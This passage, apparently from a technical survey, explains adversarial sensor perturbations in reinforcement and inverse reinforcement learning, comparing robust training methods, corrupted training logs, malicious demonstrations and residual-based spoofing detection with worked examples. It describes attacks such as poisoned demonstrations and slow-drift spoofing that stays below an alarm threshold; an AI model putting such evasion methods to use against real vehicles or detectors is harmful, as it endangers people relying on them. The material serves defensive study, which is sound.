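The main dispute is over how often the condition holds. Li and colleagues show that exceptions occur only within ε of places where two actions tie for best or where the value of an action jumps. They estimate that in complex tasks these exceptions take up about εᵈ of the state space, where d is the number of dimensions, which would be vanishingly small. That seems too optimistic. Wherever the best action changes between regions, there must be a tie or a jump along the entire border, and a strip of width 2ε along that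 border takes up a share of the space proportional to ε, however many dimensions there are.

The size of a region of the state space also matters less than how much time the robot spends in it. The corridor robot earns all its reward at the door, where the best action changes from moving to standing still.

Faint noise on every pixel usually satisfies the condition, because the altered picture shows the same scene and calls for the same action. A patch on an empty part of the table usually satisfies it in spirit, although the patched image isn't a state in the original model. A satellite position that is 30 metres off, a replayed reading, a compass deflected by a steel cabinet, or a lorry hidden from the controller will often violate it, because the true and observed states can require different actions, as a blocked road and a clear one do. Fog and low sun may satisfy or violate it, depending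 on how much detail is left.

If pixel noise leaves the best action unchanged, something else must explain why such attacks succeed. Li and colleagues attribute it to training that minimises the average error in the network's estimates rather than the largest. Suppose the estimates are right along the corridor except in strips a millimetre wide, one every ten centimetres. The average error is tiny because the strips make up only 1% of the corridor, but an attacker who can shift the reading by five centimetres can always move it into a strip. The researchers prove that in some tasks a network can be as accurate as desired on average and still have such a weak point next to every state. They therefore train the network to minimise an approximation of the largest error. On four Atari games, the resulting policies scored almost the same with and without attacks, but these attacks were small changes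 to pixels, where their condition is most plausible.

### Learned adversaries and memory

The smoothness penalty protects against a network's sensitivity, but a policy can be fragile even without a network. The controller that ran into traps in the small grid, for example, used an exact table of actions. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues therefore turned to the alternating training described earlier, in which an adversary and a controller learn against each other. Conditions in operation then resemble those in training again, at least for attacks like those the adversary discovers.

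They also gave some controllers an LSTM, a neural network that carries forward information from earlier observations. The table shows the average return with correct readings, followed by the lowest return under any of six types of attack. The error limits are the same as in the earlier comparison of random noise with learned attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
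| Ordinary | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 5,687 → −872 | 7,117 → −660 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
| Learned adversary | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,417 → 2,170 |
| Memory only | 3,060 → 784 | 2,785 → 1,259 | 5,696 → −513 | 5,609 → −886 |
| Learned adversary and memory | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,766 → 2,485 |
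| All three | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

Memory alone did little, because a controller that has never encountered false readings doesn't learn to correct them using past observations. Memory helped on all four robots when combined with a learned adversary. The paper states that the learned adversary without memory outperformed the penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but its table shows the opposite. Combining all three methods produced the most robust controller on every robot, but these controllers still lost 16% to 46% of their return under attack.

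These figures are fairly reliable by the standards of the field, because the researchers trained 21 controllers for each entry, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness. However, the figures apply only to simulated robots and to errors within the training limit. Training two networks against each other also takes a lot of computation. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) reports that a later version of the method needed two million simulated steps for HalfCheetah, while two methods that don't train an adversary needed less than 40% of that.

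### Keeping track of the possible true states

An LSTM learns how to use the past. Sun and Zheng instead have the controller keep an explicit set of possible states, so it no longer assumes that the observation is the state. After each action, the controller works out every state it could have reached, then discards those too far from the new reading.

Suppose the corridor robot's readings can be up to two metres off, and its position is always a whole number of metres. A reading of six means it is between four and eight metres. After it moves forward one metre, it must be between five and nine. If the next reading is nine, that reading alone means it is between seven and eleven, so together the two readings leave only seven, eight and nine.

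If the sensor always reads two metres short, though, the method never narrows the set of possible positions. A robot that starts at eight metres gets readings of six, seven and eight as it moves, and after every step all five positions within two metres of the reading remain possible. Because the error is constant, the readings change by exactly as much as the robot moves, so a history of readings can't reveal it. A slow drift in satellite position readings is almost as hard to detect this way.

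From the set M of possible states, Sun and Zheng's controller chooses the action with the best worst case:

a = the action that maximises min over s in M of Q(s,a).

A robot that may be at eight, nine or ten metres would wait if it expected correct readings afterwards, because moving is worth nothing if it is already at the door, while waiting is worth at least 7.29. But if the next reading leaves it with the same doubt, it will wait again, and it may never arrive. In training, Sun and Zheng therefore calculate Q from the cautious policy's own later actions under a simulated attack, so waiting loses its value if it doesn't resolve the doubt. Choosing actions the same way in training and operation also avoids a mismatch found in the penalty method, whose network learns from true states but then has to act on false ones.

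When observations are camera images, no program could list every possible true image. Sun and Zheng use a neural network to make a limited number of guesses from past observations and actions, and a diffusion model to turn a noisy game image back into one that could occur in the game. They leave open whether an attacker could manipulate the controller's set of possible states.

Belaire and colleagues object that planning for the worst possible state makes a controller too cautious when nobody is attacking. They also think the smoothness penalty makes successful attacks rarer without reducing the damage when one succeeds. In their method the controller assigns a probability to each possible true state and updates it with Bayes' rule. The objective is the adversarial counterfactual error, the return the controller could expect if the observation were true minus the return it should expect given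 its belief b. The method reduces a cumulative version,

δ(o,b) = R(o,a) − R(b,a) + γE[δ(o',b')],

where R(b,a) is the expected reward under the belief.

In the corridor, suppose the reading is ten metres and the robot is equally likely to be at eight or ten. If it stands still, the expected reward is 1 based on the reading but only 0.5 based on the belief, so the first step adds 0.5 to δ. The training method multiplies δ by a weight λ and subtracts the result from its usual measure of how good an action was. The controller therefore learns to avoid situations where a lot depends on whether the reading is true. A designer can make it more or less cautious by changing λ.

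Belaire and colleagues prove that δ differs from the true counterfactual error by at most γKΞ/(1 − γ), where K is the highest return from any state and Ξ is the limit on how much an attack can change the distribution of the next observation. This bound has the same weakness as the one from 2020. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.9 and K at its maximum of 10, the bound exceeds the highest possible return once Ξ is above 0.11. The practical case for the method therefore depends on experiments, in which the researchers report that it clearly outperformed leading alternatives on simulated walking robots, Atari games and motorway driving.

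One of those alternatives, called Protected, first trains a set of policies and then learns which works best against the actual attacker. Belaire and colleagues point out that this learning takes 800 complete runs under attack, which is impossible for a car that may crash during the first run. Their own controller updates its belief at every step. But Bayes' rule requires an assumption about how the attacker chooses the readings, and an attacker who learns of that assumption can behave differently.

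### Why small errors don't prepare a robot for a large one

Nearly all these tests allowed only small errors, and robustness to those may not help at all against satellite spoofing.

Suppose a car has three separate position sensors, each off by at most ten centimetres. One policy uses the average of their readings and another uses the median. Both estimates are off by ten centimetres in the worst case, so worst-case training within this limit gives no reason to prefer either policy. If a spoofer shifts one sensor's reading by 30 metres, the average moves by ten metres, while the median is still at most ten centimetres off. Two policies with the same worst-case score in training can therefore have position errors that differ by a factor of about 100 when a single sensor fails badly.

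The smoothness penalty has the same limit. Suppose it ensures that a ten-centimetre error changes the steering by at most 0.2 degrees. A 30-metre error is 300 times as large, so the steering could change by up to 60 degrees. Even this weak limit holds only if the penalty worked at every position in between, and training applies it only at the states the car visited.

Drone experiments by Dash and colleagues support this, since a policy trained only on false satellite positions never succeeded when the gyroscope was wrong. To protect against one badly wrong sensor, a designer has to include that case in B(s) for each sensor in turn, train on it, and give the controller a second source for the lost information.

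### More reward and less safety

In the attacks described so far, the adversary tries to reduce the reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the designer also defines a cost and requires its expected total to stay below a limit. For example, a delivery robot might receive more reward for arriving sooner but have to stay below two metres per second near people. A false observation can make the robot exceed that speed and receive more reward.

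Suppose the robot tries to drive at the speed limit of two metres per second, and an attacker makes its speed sensor read 20% low. The robot then drives at 2.5 metres per second. It covers a hundred metres in 40 seconds instead of 50 and earns a higher reward, but it is over the limit for the whole trip. An adversary that minimises reward would never find this attack, because it would make the sensor read high, so that the robot drives slowly and stays under the limit.

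A policy can thus pass every test in the tables above and still be dangerous. Anyone who monitored only the reward would conclude that the robot was doing unusually well. Even without a safety limit, false readings sometimes raise the return. The simulated Ant trained with the smoothness penalty earned 4,292 on average with correct readings and 4,986 with random noise, although such differences may partly be chance. A safety test needs an adversary whose objective is to raise the cost, just as the ANYmal experiments needed one rewarded directly for making the robot fall.

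### False readings in the training data

All of these methods assume that false readings begin after training, or that the training program has access to the true state while it simulates false readings. Sun and Zheng describe this as a common assumption. The assumption fails in batch learning, which fits a controller to a fixed log of past operation, if the log contains false readings.

A linear controller, whose command is simply proportional to the measured error, is enough to show what can happen. A cart on a rail has position x and responds to a command u by

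x_{t+1} = x_t + bu_t.

The true value of b is 1, but the engineer doesn't know it. The log contains 101 position readings y and the 100 commands between them, each either +1 or −1. The usual least-squares estimate of b is

b̂ = Σ u_t(y_{t+1} − y_t) / Σ u_t².

The engineer then programs the controller with the command u = −x/b̂, which returns the cart to zero in one step if the estimate b̂ is right. Otherwise, each step multiplies the cart's position x by 1 − b/b̂, and the cart moves further and further from zero if b̂ is less than half of b.

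Random noise has little effect. If each reading has a typical error of ten centimetres and the commands come in random order, the estimate is off by about 0.014. But suppose a spoofer makes a single reading 30 metres too high, right after a command of −1 and right before a command of +1. The cart appears to jump 30 metres forward after the backward command and 30 metres back after the forward command. These two errors lower the sum by 60 and the estimate from 1 to 0.4, so the controller pushes 2.5 times too hard. A cart that starts one metre from zero is 1.5 metres away on the other side after the first step and more than 50 metres away after ten, even though its sensor has worked perfectly since training ended.

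Some errors in a log are less harmful. A sensor that always reads two metres short does not affect b̂, because the offset cancels when the program subtracts one reading from the next. In behaviour cloning, the same offset moved the robot's stopping place. A sensor that reports only 40% of the true distance also gives an estimate of 0.4. The controller then pushes 2.5 times too hard in response to readings that are 2.5 times too small, so it works while the fault remains and fails once a technician repairs the sensor.

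The engineer could protect the estimate from the single false reading by using the median of the 100 ratios (y_{t+1} − y_t)/u_t instead of a least-squares fit. The false reading corrupts only two ratios, so the median stays at 1. An attacker would have to falsify more than a quarter of the readings to control the median. The median does not correct the error from the sensor that reports 40% of the distance, because all 100 ratios are then 0.4.

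## What do corrupted observations break in inverse reinforcement learning?

The engineer with the cart knew what the controller was for and used the log only to estimate how the cart responds. In IRL, the goal must also be inferred from the log, so a false reading can give the robot the wrong goal, and training a more robust policy afterwards doesn't correct it. Economists similarly infer people's preferences from their choices, but AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that such work typically looks at single decisions, whereas IRL deals with long sequences.

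### Where the assumptions enter

Most IRL methods assume that the expert acts nearly optimally in the true state and that the log records this state and the expert's action. They also assume that the learner, the program that infers the reward, knows how actions change the state or can estimate it from correct samples. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) describes the usual setting, in which the learner knows everything about the expert's MDP except the reward and sees the expert's path perfectly.

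Max-margin methods look for a reward under which the expert's choices beat the alternatives by as much as possible. In a version given in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learner chooses the reward that maximises

Σ_s [Q(s,a*) − max_{a≠a*} Q(s,a)],

where a* is the action the expert took in state s. The designer has to limit the size of the reward, since doubling it would double the sum. All three assumptions enter here. The formula treats a* as the right action, takes s from the log, and needs the dynamics to calculate Q. Gammelli and colleagues consider max-margin methods highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives.

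Apprenticeship learning, an influential method of this kind, compares whole paths instead of single states. It adds up the features along each of the expert's N demonstrations and averages the totals:

μ_E = (1/N) Σ_j Σ_t φ(s_t,a_t).

The learner then looks for a policy whose expected totals μ(π) are within a small distance of μ_E. If the reward is w·φ, the policy's return differs from the expert's by at most that distance times the length of w. The robot therefore does about as well as the expert even if the learner never finds the exact weights. But μ_E is computed from everything in the log, including false readings, and the robot then matches the wrong totals. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this matching method to model an adversary that watches an agent to work out its goal.

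Maximum-entropy IRL matches the same totals but allows for an imperfect expert. Of all the probability distributions over paths that reproduce the expert's average features, it picks the one with the greatest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the data. If each action's result is certain, the probability of a path τ is then proportional to e^(w·f(τ)), where f(τ) is the path's feature total, so better paths are more likely but every path remains possible. According to *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), modelling all the paths this way lets the method handle both an expert's mistakes and chance in the environment.

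The learner can't handle every mistake in the log. Suppose a courier can reach an office along a corridor or by a shortcut past a staircase, and takes the corridor on 90 of 100 trips. With a single feature, worth 1 for the corridor and 0 for the shortcut, the learner sets w so that e^w/(e^w + 1) = 0.9, which gives w = 2.2. If the sensor records the wrong route on a random 20% of trips, the log shows the corridor on about 74 trips, and w falls to 1.05. The learner still finds the right preference but underestimates its strength. If a fault swaps the routes on every trip, w becomes −2.2, and a robot trained on this reward takes the shortcut past the staircase.

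The dynamics matter because the learner has to know where the expert's alternatives would have led. If the shortcut was wet and the learner's model treats it as dry, the learner may attribute the detour to a preference for corridors. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit on the resulting loss, based on how far the expert's transition probabilities differ from the learner's, and proposes a maximum-entropy method that allows for the difference. A learner that estimates the dynamics from a corrupted log can have the same problem, as the cart did after one false position.

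### Who is deceived?

The effect of a false reading depends on whether it reaches the expert, the recorder or both. For example, a corridor has five cells and a reward for standing in cell 4, and its sensor reports a position one cell too far along. The expert knows that the goal is cell 4 and trusts the displayed position.

If only the recorder uses the faulty sensor, the expert stops in cell 4, the log shows 5, and the learner infers a reward at 5. This can happen when a person steers a robot by watching it while the robot's sensor records the log. If only the expert is deceived, the expert stops in cell 3, where the display reads 4. The log correctly shows 3, and the learner infers a reward at 3. This would happen if a driver followed a spoofed navigation display while a separate instrument recorded the car's position.

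If the expert and the learner share the faulty sensor, as when an operator steers a distant robot using the robot's own readings, the expert stops in cell 3 but the log shows cell 4. The learner correctly infers that the goal is cell 4, but a robot that keeps using the faulty sensor still stops in cell 3.

| Who receives false readings | Expert stops in | Log shows | Learner infers | Robot with a correct sensor stops in | Robot with the faulty sensor stops in |
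|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Recorder only | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Expert only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Expert and recorder | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

More generally, if the sensors of the expert, the recorder and the finished robot read too far by e_E, e_R and e_L cells, the robot stops in cell

4 − e_E + e_R − e_L.

It reaches the goal only if e_R equals e_E + e_L. Repairing the robot's sensor can therefore worsen its performance, as it did for the cloned policy.

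More demonstrations don't help, because a constant error affects all of them in the same way. A log that ends in cell 3 fits an expert who wants to be in cell 3 just as well as one who wants to be in cell 4 and misreads cell 3 as cell 4. To tell the two apart, the learner needs outside information about the expert's sensor.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with a related problem, in which the expert may be mistaken about how the environment responds. It estimates the reward and the expert's beliefs about the environment together, starting from an assumption about how accurate those beliefs are. The resulting policy was robust when the researchers assumed in advance that the beliefs were highly accurate. The method suits an expert who brakes early because they think the brakes are weak. If the expert understands the brakes but misreads the car's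 position, the learner would also have to model the expert's sensor.

### When no policy is best in every state

A constant offset leaves the expert's behaviour consistent, but an adversary that can choose a new false reading at every step may make it inconsistent. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under State Adversarial Perturbations*, a book chapter, proposes a method called SAMM-IRL for this case. According to its abstract, the false observations come from sensor spoofing, environmental interference and targeted attacks, and they invalidate the assumption that the expert acts optimally in each state.

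The three-state example from Zhang and colleagues shows why. An expert who starts in S₁, has no memory and expects the worst adversary does best by moving about one time in ten, whatever the observation. The log then contains both moving and staying for each observed state. A learner that treats every logged action as optimal must infer that the two are equally good in each state. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with this, but the true reward is not. A learner that goes by the majority action would infer that staying is right everywhere, including in S₁, where it earns nothing.

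SAMM-IRL replaces this test with one based on the return averaged over the starting states. Han and colleagues had proved that a best policy exists under this criterion. The expert's policy as a whole must then have a higher return than other policies, but its individual actions no longer have to beat their alternatives. In the example, when every trip starts in S₁, no other policy without memory has a higher worst-case return than the expert's, so the true reward is no longer ruled out.

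The abstract describes SAMM-IRL as a max-margin method that uses only perturbed states. It doesn't give the update, but max-margin methods usually alternate between finding the best policy for the current reward and changing the reward so that the expert beats every policy found so far by as much as possible.

Suppose the expert and the recorder in the five-cell corridor share the faulty sensor, and the expert starts in cell 1, where the reading is 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert's discounted totals are 1 for reading 2, 0.9 for reading 3 and 8.1 for reading 4. If the learner's first policy stands still, its totals are 10 for reading 2 and 0 for the other readings. Subtracting the learner's totals from the expert's gives −9, 0.9 and 8.1, which the learner scales and uses as its new weights. The best policy for these weights drives until the reading is 4 and then stays there. Its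 totals match the expert's, so the learner stops after one update without having used a true position.

The abstract calls the set of perturbed states "belief" space. This is a little confusing because a belief elsewhere, as in Belaire and colleagues' method, is a set of probabilities for the possible true states. Here it seems to mean only what the sensors reported.

With an adversary, finding the best policy for the current reward becomes the hard step. The chapter claims to prove that a robust optimal policy exists, that this step's calculations are contractions under both fixed and adaptive adversaries, and that the number of max-margin updates is bounded. Zhang and colleagues had already proved the contraction property for evaluating a fixed policy, and the abstract doesn't specify how far the new proof extends that result. Convergence is also little evidence that the learned reward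 is right, since the corridor learner converged in one step to a reward that peaks at reading 4, regardless of what that reading meant.

According to the abstract, SAMM-IRL recovered the reward and imitated the expert better than the baselines under adversarial observations, both in GridWorld, a simulated world of squares, and in continuous-control tasks. The abstract names no baselines and gives no numbers, so the size of the advantage is unknown. It also doesn't specify whether the expert saw the true states, so it is unclear whether the experiments match the recorder-only case in the corridor or the shared-sensor case.

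The older state-by-state test may still be good enough against many attacks. Li and colleagues argue that the true state and the false one usually share the same best action. When they do, the logged action is also right for the logged state. In the corridor, a recorder that reads one cell too far logs "forward" in cell 2 when the expert is in cell 1, and forward is the right action in both cells. The logged actions are wrong only around the goal, which is what IRL is meant to find. There, the log shows the expert driving forward from cell 4 and stopping at cell 5. Maximum-entropy IRL also counts visits, so logging them in the wrong cell changes its totals even where the actions agree.

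### Does the learned reward describe true states?

A reward learned from perturbed states is a function of sensor readings, R̂(o). Whether it can be applied directly to true positions depends on whether the expert saw the same perturbed readings as the recorder. Suppose each reading is one cell too high. If only the recorder's readings were perturbed, the learner has to convert the reward using R(s) = R̂(s + 1), which moves a peak at reading 5 to cell 4. If the expert acted on the same perturbed readings, the learned peak is already correct at cell 4, and the conversion would wrongly move it to cell 3. Someone who has only the log can't tell which case applies.

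Sometimes no translation exists because different positions give the same reading. Suppose the sensor can't report more than 5, so cells 4 and 5 both read 5, and that cell 4 is worth 1 while cell 5 now contains a staircase worth −10. Even a learner that received the rewards along with the readings could give reading 5 only an average. That average is 0.45 if the expert was in cell 4 on 95% of the steps with that reading, but −1.2 if a clumsier expert was there on only 80% of them. The learned reward therefore depends partly on how often the expert strayed onto the stairs. An adversary that changes its rule causes a similar problem, because the same reading can correspond to different positions on different days.

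A reward learned over sensor readings may be good enough for pure imitation, because a robot with the same sensor and the same errors can stop at the reading where the expert stopped. But people often prefer IRL to behaviour cloning because they can use the learned reward on a different robot or in a new place, and a reward over readings loses much of this advantage. SAMM-IRL's abstract reports better reward recovery, but the value of that result depends on whether the researchers compared the learned reward with the true one over true states.

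### When the recorder makes random errors

The learner can do much better if it knows how the recorder errs. For the courier, let p be the true share of trips along the corridor. If the sensor confuses the routes on 20% of trips, the log shows the corridor on a share

q = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p).

With q at 0.74, the learner can solve for p and recover the true 0.9, but only if the sensor's error rate is 20%. If the sensor errs on just 10% of trips, the logged share is 0.82 and the same calculation gives 1.03, which is impossible for a share. A learner would probably use 1 instead and infer that the courier never takes the shortcut.

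Shahryari and Doshi extend this idea to whole paths. In their example, an intruder wants to slip past a patrolling robot but has to stay hidden, so it mostly hears the patroller rather than sees it. The patroller knows its own state, so only the intruder has poor information. The intruder can work out the patroller's distance from the sound's intensity, which falls with the square of the distance. To learn what the patroller is doing, the intruder also needs to hear whether the sound is getting louder or fainter. Shahryari and Doshi therefore fit a continuous curve to the sound within each time step. Their method can also combine a microphone with a camera that has a different error rate.

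Picking the most likely state at each moment would ignore what the patroller can physically do and what it probably wants. Shahryari and Doshi use expectation-maximisation instead, which alternates between two calculations. From the current reward, the learner works out the probability of each true path T given the sounds ω,

P(T|ω) ∝ P(ω|T)P(T),

and averages the features over these paths. It then adjusts the reward to match the averages, which changes P(T), and starts again. In the corridor, a reading that jumped from 2 to 5 and back would count for little, because the robot can't move that fast. The drawback is that the reward influences the reconstruction of the paths from which the learner infers the reward. The problem isn't convex, so a bad first guess can lead to a wrong answer that seems to confirm itself.

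The method also needs P(ω|T), the sensor's error probabilities, which few engineers know for a camera and the neural network that processes its images. In *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model*, Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2023) estimate them from the demonstrations. Their robot learns to sort onions using videos of a person who inspects them and puts the blemished ones in a bin. If the camera misses a blemish, the person appears to the learner to be throwing away a good onion.

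The method describes each observation with eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the onion has a blemish, and treats errors in the features as independent. If the camera gets the blemish right 70% of the time and the hand's position 90% of the time, it gets both right 63% of the time, and gets the position right but the blemish wrong 27% of the time. The method estimates such probabilities from the confidence scores that the vision networks attach to their output, and updates the estimates and the reward as new videos arrive.

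The learned policy chose the same action as the expert in 96% of states. A simpler version that treated the observations as correct when estimating the error rates reached about 70%. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), a popular method that doesn't model the sensor, never exceeded 48%. Each policy then sorted 24 simulated onions, half of them blemished.

| Sorter | Blemished onions put in the bin (of 12) | Good onions put in the bin (of 12) |
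|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 7 | 0 |
| Learned observation model | 8 | 1 |
| Simpler observation model | 8 | 3 |
| AIRL | 5 | 4 |

The difference between one and three good onions in the bin could easily be chance, so the agreement with the expert's actions is better evidence. A second test, using a simulated patrol with deliberate errors of 30% in two observation features, gave similar results. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that errors in different features may not be independent, and that the learned error probabilities were not exact.

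Confidence scores help if the network tends to assign low confidence to its errors. But a network fooled by a printed patch may assign high confidence to its mistake, and the readings of a position sensor that is always one cell off show no sign of uncertainty. The method is therefore reasonable for a dim or cluttered workshop, but not against an attacker who has studied the vision network.

The "adversarial" in AIRL describes the training, in which one network tries to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, rather than an attack. Shrestha (2025), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Noisy Observations*, found that noise in the demonstrations makes AIRL worse, and combined AIRL with two techniques for learning hidden representations. In four standard simulated environments, these additions helped the learner recover the reward but were less effective at reproducing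 the expert's behaviour. The thesis abstract doesn't explain this difference, but the shared-sensor corridor shows one way it can arise, since a robot there has the right reward and still stops in the wrong cell.

### When the log leaves something out

An expert can also look irrational because the log lacks something the expert knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for everyone else. Doctors always choose correctly, but the database doesn't include blood pressure. Ordinary IRL may then infer that B is always better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

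Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing for all the decisions to look optimal. Their method first runs ordinary IRL on the log, then holds the learned reward fixed and gives each recorded episode its own small adjustments that raise or lower the reward for particular actions in particular regions of the recorded state. A penalty keeps these adjustments as small as possible, and their average total size measures how much information may be missing.

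The method was tested on simulated navigation, a cancer simulator and real records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Some information was deliberately hidden in all three, though the intensive-care records may also lack things the doctors knew. Accuracy is the share of the expert's actions that the model predicts, and for navigation it covers only the places where hidden information affects the choice.

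| Task | What was hidden or shown | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One hidden fact, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | One hidden fact, two decisions | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two hidden facts, two decisions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | One weak predictor hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
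| Cancer | Only time and two tissue measurements shown | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Only time shown | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded measurements shown | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors shown | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Only time shown | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The higher accuracy proves little, because the method fits the adjustments to the same actions it predicts. For intensive care, it can fit 120 numbers per patient, although the penalty pushes many of them towards zero. The sizes of the adjustments are more convincing, because they depend on the number of hidden facts rather than the number of decisions, and they barely change when the researchers add measurements that hardly help to predict treatment. The sizes can be compared only within a task, and they measure changes to the reward, so they can't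 be converted into metres of sensor error.

The method detects cases where similar recorded states lead to different actions, so it misses a constant offset. In the corridor, a faulty recorder shows the expert stopping at 5 on every trip. Ordinary IRL fits these records perfectly without any adjustment, so the measure indicates that nothing is missing. The method can also indicate missing information when there is none, because doctors who make mistakes leave the same kind of log as doctors who act on information that nobody recorded.

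### Demonstrations designed to mislead

A log can be accurate in every detail and still teach the wrong reward if a demonstrator wants it to. Alipanah (2025), in *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, studied an attacker who contributes a fraction δ of the demonstrations. The attacker looks for the behaviour that earns the lowest true return while its average features stay within a distance ε of the expert's, so that it doesn't stand out. If the learned policy reproduces the average features of the mixed data, its true return is

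V = (1 − δ)V_E + δV_A,

where V_E and V_A are the returns of the expert and the attacker. The attacker therefore does most damage by demonstrating the worst behaviour that the limit allows. Because the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the loss can't exceed δε times the length of the true weight vector.

Alipanah tested the attack in two small simulated worlds, with 1,000 demonstrations in each data set. In CliffWorld, the robot has ten steps to reach a goal worth 10 points, and it loses 10 points for falling off the cliff and 1 for each step. Making 10% of the demonstrations malicious lowered the final policy's return about as much as making 50% random, under the same similarity limit. By the formula above, the malicious demonstrations must have been about five times as bad as the random ones. In Four Rooms, a larger world with 50 steps and a hazard penalty of only 3 points,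 the malicious data did less harm, and the difference between its effect and that of random data was smaller. Alipanah attributes this to the larger space, longer trips and milder penalties.

The formula describes a policy that copies the mixture, but the thesis trains its final policies to maximise the learned reward, which can produce different behaviour. If the malicious courier takes the shortcut on every trip, a robot that maximises the learned reward would use the corridor every time until the malicious share passed 44%, then switch entirely to the stairs. In the experiments, the return often fell roughly in a straight line, so the formula seems to be a fair guide for these two worlds.

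How hard the attack is to detect depends on the limit ε, which went as high as 10 in CliffWorld. If the features record which cell the robot occupies, the totals of two ten-step paths differ by at most about 14, so a limit of 10 allows behaviour very different from the expert's. The attacker also knew the expert's demonstrations and the environment's dynamics, which Alipanah calls a worst-case assumption. As a possible defence, she trained a network to compress each path into a short list of numbers. Malicious and genuine paths formed separate groups in Four Rooms but overlapped in CliffWorld, where the attack was more dangerous.

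Better sensors don't help against this attack, because the sensors were already accurate. In the five-cell corridor, a hostile demonstrator who stops in cell 5 produces the same log as an honest one who stops in cell 4 but whose recorder reads one cell too far. An engineer who mistakes the attack for a recorder error will recalibrate a sensor that works. Only information from outside the log can distinguish the two cases, such as who supplied the demonstration or what a separate camera shows.

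### Which method suits which source?

Methods with an observation model are best suited to environmental interference, as long as the errors vary. Fog is harder to handle than electronic noise because it corrupts many features at once, while Arora and colleagues assume that the features err independently. If a spoofer adds a constant offset, or a steel cabinet beside the robot's usual route distorts the readings, the log stays consistent and none of these methods can correct it without outside information. Of these methods, only SAMM-IRL is designed for an attacker who picks the worst reading at every step.

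| Problem | Method | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Random recording errors with known probabilities | Expectation-maximisation | The right error probabilities |
| Random recording errors with unknown probabilities | Learned observation model | Confidence scores that are low when the camera is wrong |
| Constant offset | Comparison with a known position | Knowing which sensors the expert and the recorder used |
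| Worst-case readings chosen at each step | SAMM-IRL | Claims that so far rest on an abstract |
| Information missing from the log | Minimal reward adjustments | Experts who act almost optimally |
| Expert who misjudges the machine's response | Joint estimate of reward and beliefs | A good guess at how accurate the beliefs are |
| Malicious demonstrations | Checks on who supplied the data | Records of where each demonstration came from |

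*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Control with Unknown States* (Lian, Xue and Nguyen, 2025) presents a related method from control engineering, which models the expert as a player in a game against the most harmful disturbance. The method reconstructs the expert's goal from the commands and the measured outputs, without access to the states. This model of the expert fits an autopilot designed for gusts better than a person with a joystick, who probably never worked out the worst case.

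Even with a correct reward, a robot can still be misled by false readings once it starts work. *Adversarial Attacks Against Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that deep IRL and imitation policies were less robust to adversarial inputs than policies from ordinary deep reinforcement learning with no special defence. A designer can therefore treat the recovered reward as a starting point and train the policy against false readings. In *Adversarially Robust Imitation Learning*, Wang et al. instead train a policy to copy an expert without using a reward, alternating with the training of an adversary that corrupts the policy's observations. The expert has to be available throughout training to show the right action, which is practical when the expert is another program in a simulator but hardly practical when it is a person who would have to answer at every step.

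## Can a controller tell that its observations are false, and what can it do then?

A controller that detects a false reading can ignore it, check it or stop the robot. To detect one, it needs something to compare the reading with, such as its own prediction or another sensor. Many vehicles already compare readings with predictions, though usually to smooth out noise rather than to catch an attacker.

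### Residuals and slow drift

A filter estimates a vehicle's position from its motion and its sensor readings. At each step it adds the distance u that the wheels have covered to its last estimate x̂, which gives the reading it expects. The residual r is the gap between the actual reading y and this prediction:

r_t = y_t − (x̂_{t−1} + u_t).

The filter then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. If it corrects by 0.2 of each residual, the new estimate is

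x̂_t = x̂_{t−1} + u_t + 0.2r_t.

An alarm sounds when the residual exceeds a limit, say three metres. If a spoofer shifts the reading by 30 metres at once, the residual is 30 metres and the alarm sounds immediately. A spoofer who shifts it by 0.1 metres per step can cause almost the same error in silence. Each step adds 0.1 metres to the residual, but the filter has already absorbed a fifth of the previous one:

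r_{t+1} = 0.8r_t + 0.1.

The residual starts at 0.1 metres and settles at 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 metres, far below the alarm limit. After 300 steps the reading is wrong by 30 metres and the estimate by 29.6. A car steering by this estimate would appear to be in the right lane throughout.

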